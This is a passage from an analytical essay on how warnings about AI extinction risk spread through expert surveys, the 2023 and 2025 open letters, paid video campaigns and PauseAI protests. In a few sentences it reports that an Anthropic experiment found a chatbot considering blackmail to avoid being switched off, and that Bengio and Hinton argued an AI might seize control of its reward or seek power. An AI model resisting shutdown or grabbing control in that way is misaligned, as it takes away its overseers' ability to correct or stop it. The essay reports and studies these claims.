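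The distance was smaller than this suggests. One of the six, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and he and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt had both been in Puerto Rico. The acknowledgements thank Karnofsky, as well as Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute. Frickel and Gross would describe the paper's distancing as positioning against competitors, though here the competitors were also friends and patrons. The paper disclosed the grant and cited Bostrom's book.

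### From extinction to "robust and beneficial"

The wording became milder as the audience changed from philosophers to engineers.

| Date | Text | Words for the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Bostrom's paper on existential risk | Human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico programme | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" |
| January 2015 | Open letter | "potential pitfalls" |
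| July 2015 | Grant announcement | "unintended, or even potentially disastrous, consequences" |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "unintended and harmful behavior" |

The research agenda that accompanied the letter combined the two vocabularies. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began with unemployment, driverless cars, privacy and computer security, then turned to long-term risks, and mentioned superintelligence by name only near the end. They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest sum even if a fire is unlikely.

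They also quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, followed by its support for more research. They replaced the panel's scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" with an ellipsis, which makes the panel look more open to their long-term concerns than it was.

The softer language attracted signatures and grants, and it gave students a subject they could publish on. It also improved the argument by making it easier to test, because researchers can disprove a claim about reward hacking with an experiment but can't test a claim about the first superintelligence until one exists.

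The drawback was that a broken vase and human extinction now came under the same heading. A signature no longer showed whether the signer feared extinction, and the question of whether anyone should build such machines at all dropped out of the discussion. The word "accident" also draws attention to design mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases to identify what such frameworks leave out. Solving all five would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous system to beat a rival.

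### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. All three had played down the danger while Russell was raising it. In 2023, after seeing what the new language models could do, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

Hinton left Google that May, aged 75, so that he could talk about the danger without considering how his words affected the company. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He no longer thought so, partly because computers can share what they learn more easily than brains can. A neural network stores what it has learned as the strengths of its connections, which are numbers that a computer can copy exactly. A thousand copies of one network can each train on different books and then combine their changes, so that every copy learns from all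 the books. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Language models also held far more knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested to him that their learning method might be better than ours. In his view, a system smarter than people would learn that more control helped it succeed at any task.

Bengio argued that even if engineers learned to make a superintelligence that faithfully follows its instructions, someone could instruct it to do harm, and one such person might be enough. Without alignment, a system trained to seek reward might take control of the reward and then protect it from people. He had earlier expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but now put it 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be dangerous,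 which suggests that evidence was not the only reason for his own earlier calm.

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became the company's chief AI scientist, saw the same systems and drew the opposite conclusion. He argues that a program that predicts text has no adequate model of the physical world and cannot really plan, so human-level AI will need a design that nobody has yet. He expects engineers to make that design safe as they develop it, just as they made jet engines reliable by building and improving them. He also thinks the desire to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines will lack it unless people put it there. He left the company in late 2025 to work on an alternative to language models.

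The rapid progress of language models since 2023 has weakened LeCun's forecast about their limits, but his point about motives does not depend on that forecast. Russell replies with Bostrom's point that self-preservation requires no such instinct. LeCun's best answer is that designers can make limits part of what the machine pursues, so that it never considers plans that break them. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can write adequate limits for a machine that acts across the whole world. The trouble with the vase supports Russell, though LeCun can fairly say that engineers rarely get a design right on paper first.

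These cases support the rival explanation, that progress in AI persuaded researchers. Hinton and Bengio had known about the argument for years, and new systems changed their minds without the help of a student club or a grant. But progress alone cannot explain why LeCun did not change his mind.

### Counting opinions

In 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", yet he was plainly worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe responded in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential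 Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential.

In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad overall. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. For a much larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 replied. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5 per cent.

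That stability is hard to reconcile with the rival explanation. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had said in 2022. So rapid progress changed their view of when such machines would come but not of how dangerous they would be. The 2023 figures are dated, since respondents gave them before AI agents were in common use. The samples also differ, because AI Impacts surveyed researchers from a wider range of conferences in 2023.

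Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections to the 2023 survey. Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter and accepted funding from the institute, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from a doomer's perspective. Some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines better than humans at everything. That assumption can raise the reported risk. A researcher who sees a 50 per cent chance of such machines, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they arrive, should report 10 per cent to a question that assumes them and 5 per cent to one that doesn't.

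Wording affected other answers too. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap probably means that respondents had not worked out their estimates carefully. Tim van Erven, an Amsterdam researcher who regretted taking part, also objected that the questions never specified how extinction would happen.

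About one in seven of those invited replied. If everyone who ignored the email thought the risk was zero, only about 7 per cent of the whole group would put it at 5 per cent or more. The true figure is probably well above that minimum, because people ignore surveys for many reasons. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored this one because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Whether people reply can be related to their opinions. In an earlier poll by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 64 per cent of delegates to a conference on human-level AI replied, compared with 31 per cent overall, and they expected human-level AI sooner than the other respondents did.

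The last objection was that AI Impacts had received grants from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders, and that its lead researcher, Katja Grace, had signed the 2015 letter as a MIRI researcher. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied. She thought at least one survey should ask the question. The funding is a reason to examine the survey's wording closely, but it does not explain why thousands of researchers with no connection to the funders gave the estimates they did.

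For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated.

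Only 21 per cent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

The evidence that familiarity with AI safety makes researchers more worried is thin. The strongest correlation between familiarity and the main beliefs was −0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. LeCun knows the argument well and still rejects it.

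Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Respondents rated the passage by Russell most convincing, but opinions barely moved, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. A five-minute reading is a weak intervention, but the result fits Frickel and Gross's view that people change their minds more through sustained contact than through a single encounter with an argument.

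### Why the experts still disagree

The researchers differ over what counts as evidence. Field cites Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from faults in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which starts from the limit of very advanced ones. One of Field's respondents complained that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph. Someone taking the philosophical approach would answer that data on extinction will come too late to be useful. Each approach is sensible for some dangers, but nobody has shown which is right for the risk of extinction from AI.

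Researchers are also competing over what the field should study. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a smokescreen for more urgent harms, and AI ethics researchers pressed that charge harder after the open letters of 2023. Dietterich wanted funders to pay for careful analysis of each risk instead of polls. Frickel and Gross would expect the argument to be bitter, because deciding which danger is real also determines who gets grants and students.

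Many researchers resent how the extinction argument affects their reputation. Etzioni compared people worried about AI to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell and colleagues objected to people calling their agenda "anti-AI". Russell blamed "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against attack, and argued that ignoring risks would hurt the field more, as the Chernobyl accident had hurt nuclear power. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further, comparing doubters to sceptics in other areas of science, which assumes that the danger is as well established as, say, climate change. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, an estimate most of his profession does not share.

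Employers also matter. Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook when they dismissed the danger, and Hinton thought he had to leave Google to discuss it freely. But Amodei and Olah worked at Google when they wrote their paper, and the founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 letter while Google owned their company. In Field's survey, which included only 18 industry staff, they agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. They were also less likely to say that safety work wastes time. A salary can make people reluctant to speak without changing what they believe, so what people say after leaving AI companies, as some did in 2026, may reveal more than a poll of those who stayed.

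## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and the appeal to the general public

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of more powerful systems. The institute had worded its 2015 letter so that researchers of almost any opinion could sign, but it wrote the new one for governments and newspaper readers. Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that May, and the institute published a further statement in October 2025.

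| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction | A range, from economic obsolescence to extinction |
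| Comparison | Human cloning, eugenics and other halted work | Pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Signatures | 31,810 | Over 300 at release | Over 700 at release, later 134,015 |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause and described how it should work. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the main companies. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

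The 2023 letter made the case for a pause with four questions. Should people let machines flood them with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation? The letter did not use the word "extinction". The first two questions were close to the concerns of AI ethics, and the references listed the paper over which Google had forced out Timnit Gebru just above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

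The letter compared AI development with work that societies had chosen to restrict, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 after halting their own experiments. That precedent is weaker than it looks because the biologists were a small profession with little money at stake, while the AI companies were racing one another for customers. The institute thought the companies might privately welcome a pause, since a promise by all of them would remove the competitive pressure on each.

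Future of Life Institute staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others. By the end of March, the signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added false names.

No major company paused. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The institute pointed instead to effects on officials, saying UNESCO had used the letter to press governments to adopt its principles on AI ethics.

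### Why extinction stood beside pandemics and nuclear war

The May statement was 22 words long and did not include a call to stop anything. According to Fortune (2023), more than 300 people had signed it at release. They included Hinton and Bengio, who had recently changed their minds about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Eric Horvitz signed 14 years after he convened the panel that wanted scientists to reassure the public.

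The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who worries privately but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows them all at once that others share their worry. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also wanted to reach people outside the field. He told ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

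He explained the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions to prepare for AI before it took anyone by surprise. Efforts to prevent nuclear war showed that rival states could cooperate to reduce a danger they shared. The comparisons also helped readers who knew nothing about AI. A minister who had never heard of instrumental convergence already had officials working on epidemics and nuclear treaties, and could treat extinction from AI as the same kind of problem.

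The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear weapons probably also made the one-sentence statement easier for AI companies to sign. A country can ban human cloning, but governments live with pandemics and nuclear weapons and try to manage them. The head of an AI company could therefore agree with the whole statement and keep building AI. However, extinction by AI has no past cases, and the comparisons could not make up for that.

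Officials responded quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In California the Center helped to draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them and made companies liable for harm. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

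### Signatories from outside technology

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that experts and officials would not be enough. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told TIME that superintelligence might be only one or two years away. He thought the only thing likely to stop AI companies was a widespread realisation, at every level of society, that people did not want it.

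The institute therefore recruited people with their own followings. Prince Harry and Meghan signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, an adviser to the Pope, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. It recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters while his White House was reducing limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that the earlier debate had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He had written to the heads of the big American developers without expecting them to sign. He hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the government stepped in.

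The Future of Life Institute kept its *Statement on Superintelligence* short so that such different people could agree to it. Its preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost liberties, extinction and threats to national security, and signatories could pick whichever troubled them. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about machines that groom children and serve advertisements. Kim wanted moral limits. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

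Each audience could fit the text to what it already cared about, a method Frickel and Gross would recognise. But signatories who support the prohibition for different reasons may disagree about when to lift it. The second condition for lifting it, strong public support, is also a change from the engineers' approach of 2015 and 2016. Even if researchers solved alignment, the prohibition would stay until the public agreed to end it.

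The institute released a poll with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who chose another answer, including the undecided, as an opponent.

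More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the first evening, according to the Future of Life Institute. The statement's page has shown 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The lower figure is probably an older count.

Critics mostly said a ban would not work, because a country that stopped alone would hand the lead to China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with a model of two states that can each race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the institute.

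Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely if both pause. Racing while its rival pauses carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, but raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent if catastrophe is avoided. If a win is worth 1, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 × 0.7 minus 0.15 × C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. Pausing is then better whenever C is above about 0.63, so a government that thinks catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good should pause if its rival does.

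A state has less reason to pause if its rival races anyway, because the danger remains whatever the first state does. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is currently limited room for a stable moratorium. Whether states would agree to one depends largely on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and the open letters were trying to change that belief.

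In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop a plan for an AI slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### The objection from AI ethics

Many researchers who study the present harms of AI thought the letters of 2023 did damage. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that it took money and lawmakers' time away from people AI was already hurting. Critics also thought the talk of extinction flattered AI companies, because it made their products sound enormously powerful and made the companies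 seem like the only people able to control them.

The institute replied that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. This answers the charge of indifference but not Buolamwini's objection, because people who care about two problems can still draw attention away from one of them.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) restated the objection for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. He began with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, he argued, instead talk up future dangers to make present ones look small. European and American policy papers from before 2023 did not list the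 collapse of society among the risks of AI. Von der Leyen then took up the warning and, in the same speech, praised rules that the companies had volunteered to follow.

The timing supports part of this, because official language did change within months. The account of motive is weaker. Kayser-Bril attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety wrote it. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, sells no AI. Tobacco companies denied harm to avoid regulation, whereas a warning of extinction invites it, and AI companies fought the California bill that came out of that warning. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, complained in November 2023 that speculative predictions were crowding out nearer problems, which is close to the ethicists' argument. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it less likely that executives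 had a secret plan than that they noticed the story was useful, and the second explanation fits Altman's signature better.

Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support and a habit of describing machines as if they were people. Few of the papers considered who owns the infrastructure or how much power the large technology companies have. Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and states are building AI into society now.

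### Whether attention really moved

The evidence so far mostly suggests that talk of extinction does not displace concern about present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

Funding for work on current harms also continued after the letters. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, about four times as much per year. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also received more per year from Ford than before. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for this work. Grants take months to arrange, though, so the August awards may reflect decisions made before the letters.

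Google search data suggest the same. An analyst who works in AI governance estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so the evidence is weak, but it shows no sign of a large loss of interest in the other topics.

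The best evidence that concern about extinction drew attention away from other harms comes from the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction. The organisers said existing national and international bodies could handle the other harms better. An agenda has limited room, so the critics had a point about that meeting.

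Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is worried about another effect, which counting searches or grants would not detect. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that the money flowing to both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, and civil rights get less attention than they need.

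### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Others sought wording that many people could sign, but Yudkowsky's institute prioritized saying what it thought was true. MIRI (2024) announced that it now put policy and communications ahead of the technical research it had done for two decades. Its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

Advisers had told the institute to be diplomatic and save its credibility. It refused, partly because it thought many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full warning would justify such a drastic measure. It said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable. Its main audience was policymakers and their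 advisers. It also addressed the public, because elected officials want to please voters, but it left street protest to others.

As part of the plan, Yudkowsky and Soares published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. The rest of their reasoning is close to Bostrom's but leaves out his calculations about future lives.

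*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks compare it with other books on sale at the same time and do not show how many people bought it. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of the year, according to its page on the library app Libby. Scott Alexander reviewed it sympathetically in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, where he recalls asking MIRI, while he was advising on grants, why he should fund it ahead of groups with better-known supporters. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". Alexander described himself and most people in AI safety as uncertain.

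The book's website also has a page where readers can promise to march in Washington for an international treaty against building such machines. The promise binds only if 100,000 people make it, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the page's designer, doubts that small protests achieve much. Someone who would gladly join a large crowd but would feel foolish in a group of 20 can sign up knowing that the march will happen only if enough others do too.

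By a count made in 2026, little more than 1,000 people had signed the pledge to march, about 1 per cent of the 100,000 needed. Signing committed them to nothing until the target was met, so the low number suggests that the page had reached few people or that few of its readers wanted to march. The high target may also have put people off, since they were unlikely to feel part of a movement when it was so far from being met.

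### Paying video makers

Other groups paid established video creators to reach the public. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

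The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time dealt with the effects of AI on society. One had previously covered romance novels. Another, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70 per cent women and talks mostly about work. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade, advised the fellows to avoid the community's jargon. He finds that strangers in bars ask questions when he tells them "we might all die".

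In the 1940s, researchers studying American elections found that people who followed politics closely influenced the voters they knew more than newspapers or radio did. Video makers loosely resemble these acquaintances. Their viewers see them every week but never meet them, so the contact is weaker than in the laboratories and student clubs that Frickel and Gross had in mind.

Sponsoring a presenter does not guarantee their agreement. Hank Green, the SciShow presenter, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship but still leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was silly. Pursuing views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being switched off. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in the research paper. The video then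 reached 10 million views.

### Whether the extinction message persuades

The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, doubts that warnings of extinction can mobilise the public at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the institute released its superintelligence statement. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times and had to choose between messages instead of approving them all.

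Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Jobs also had a drawback, because people in focus groups cared about their work but thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom connected the problem with politics.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why appeals to extinction did poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember best what affects their own lives. Nuclear war is a counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* helped change opinion about it. They answer that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory at the time. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after reports that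 a teenager had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

The study is useful evidence about Frickel and Gross's proposition on framing because it measures what an audience cares about separately from whether a movement grew. But it only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade more people than saying nothing would. It tested just three of the many ways to talk about extinction, and it measured what people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition. MIRI could add that its main audience is officials and their advisers, whom an online panel of the general public does not represent.

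A campaign that wins people over on jobs may also find that they want job protection, which a government could grant without slowing the race to superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for stronger rules in general, but their test could not show that it does.

The ranking gave no reason to expect the surge in sign-ups that PauseAI UK saw in September 2026 after an explicit warning of extinction. By then, though, news of rogue AI agents may have made the danger seem less abstract.

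## PauseAI and the first street protests

In May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to campaign for one. He founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht and took its name from the institute's open letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Unlike the letters, which had depended on famous signatories, PauseAI needed people willing to protest in the street.

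### Small protests on well-chosen dates

On 23 May five of them stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to protest against an AI event the company was hosting. One held a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". In its press release, PauseAI (2023) said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half its engineers thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is easy to grasp but loose, because engineers can inspect an aeroplane and count past crashes, while the researchers were guessing about a machine that nobody had built. In the larger survey that AI Impacts ran later that year, the median answer was 5 per cent.

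PauseAI's modest demand that day was for governments to hold a summit on the dangers of AI. In November the British government held one at Bletchley Park. The five-person protest in Brussels probably had little influence on that decision, since GPT-4 and the open letters had already alarmed officials.

PauseAI lists 14 protests between 19 May and 1 November 2023, six of them in London, though it marks two of the 14 as not officially its own. One of those two took place on 24 May at University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking on a world tour. Many news outlets covered the protest because they were already following Altman, who had just met the prime minister.

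On 21 October people protested in seven places in six countries, with the coming summit at Bletchley Park as their target. Holly Elmore, who now leads the American group, called the day's action the largest AI safety protest to date. In a press release for the day, PauseAI (2023) complained that the British government planned no strong regulation, and quoted the government's representative, Matt Clifford, as saying that a pause "would be premature". On 1 November protesters gathered outside Bletchley Park.

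PauseAI timed later international protests to such meetings too. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, it held protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway, before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A larger round for the Paris summit of February 2025 added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Summits suit a group that wants an international treaty because they bring ministers from many countries together in front of reporters. At each protest, PauseAI demanded a halt to developing the most advanced AI until its makers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.

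On 30 June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. PauseAI called it the group's biggest protest yet. The complaint was narrower than usual. DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without keeping earlier promises about how it would assess the risks of new models. The protesters also said that AI companies were less regulated than sandwich shops.

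In August more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI UK about the same broken promises. In covering the letter, TIME established that DeepMind had not let the government's AI Security Institute test the model before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK takes some of the credit, but the only evidence of its influence is the timing, and Google may have planned to give access anyway.

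Attendance rose from five people in Brussels to 60 in London, which is one doubling every seven months. PauseAI UK gives the same rough estimate for its own protests. But two small crowds in different cities are weak evidence of a trend. The London protest also took place around PauseCon, the group's first training conference, which had brought about 60 volunteers to the city, so much of the crowd may have come for the conference. Even if the trend is real, a crowd of 60 that doubles every seven months would take about eight years to reach a million.

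### Chat server, chapters and charter

PauseAI began as a server on Discord, an online chat service. Members joined a weekly call, and a few started groups in their own countries by handing out leaflets or writing to politicians. Most had never organised anything. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes call the early growth "a bit of a random walk", because a group could collapse when one or two people got busy or moved away.

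PauseAI has its organisers train other organisers. In Germany a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people plan and advertise their first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with the other groups. If the local leader drops out, the national group keeps the local group running. At PauseCon, volunteers learned to lobby and to speak in public, and studied how governments might enforce a pause. After the conference, the German organisers collected the signatures of 152 professors for a statement in favour of firm limits on AI. Another volunteer started and paid for the next conference, which drew about eighty people to Brussels in February 2026.

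Until late 2025, around twenty people shared the leadership and made decisions on Discord, with a different subset at each meeting. That December, a small paid team led by Fournes took over, and Meindertsma moved to the board. PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, which run their own campaigns but must adopt a common charter and code of conduct. The central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the name.

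PauseAI US, which Elmore directs, is a separate organisation and cooperates with the others only informally. It welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason as long as they accept its proposed solutions, its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

Much of PauseAI's work is lobbying politicians. With a tool called Activoice, a supporter can send a politician a personal email in under a minute. In early 2026 twelve national groups used it in a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The British group proposed the parliamentary debate on AI safety held in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. German volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

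PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Da Rui and Fournes want protests to show politicians how many ordinary voters care, and they fear that lawbreaking would frighten those voters away. Members who found this too cautious left and founded Stop AI. PauseAI also cannot control everyone who uses its open chat server. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on the group's Discord. PauseAI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

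### Running out of money

PauseAI's work has cost under $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. Large donors to AI safety mostly preferred to fund research. In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes announced that the central organisation's money would last only until October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep operating. With $1 million it could hire regional organisers and a fundraiser, and with $3.5 million it could run paid advertising for the first time. The British group, which costs about £100,000 a year, had central funding only until the end of June, and its early appeals to individual donors brought in about £5,000.

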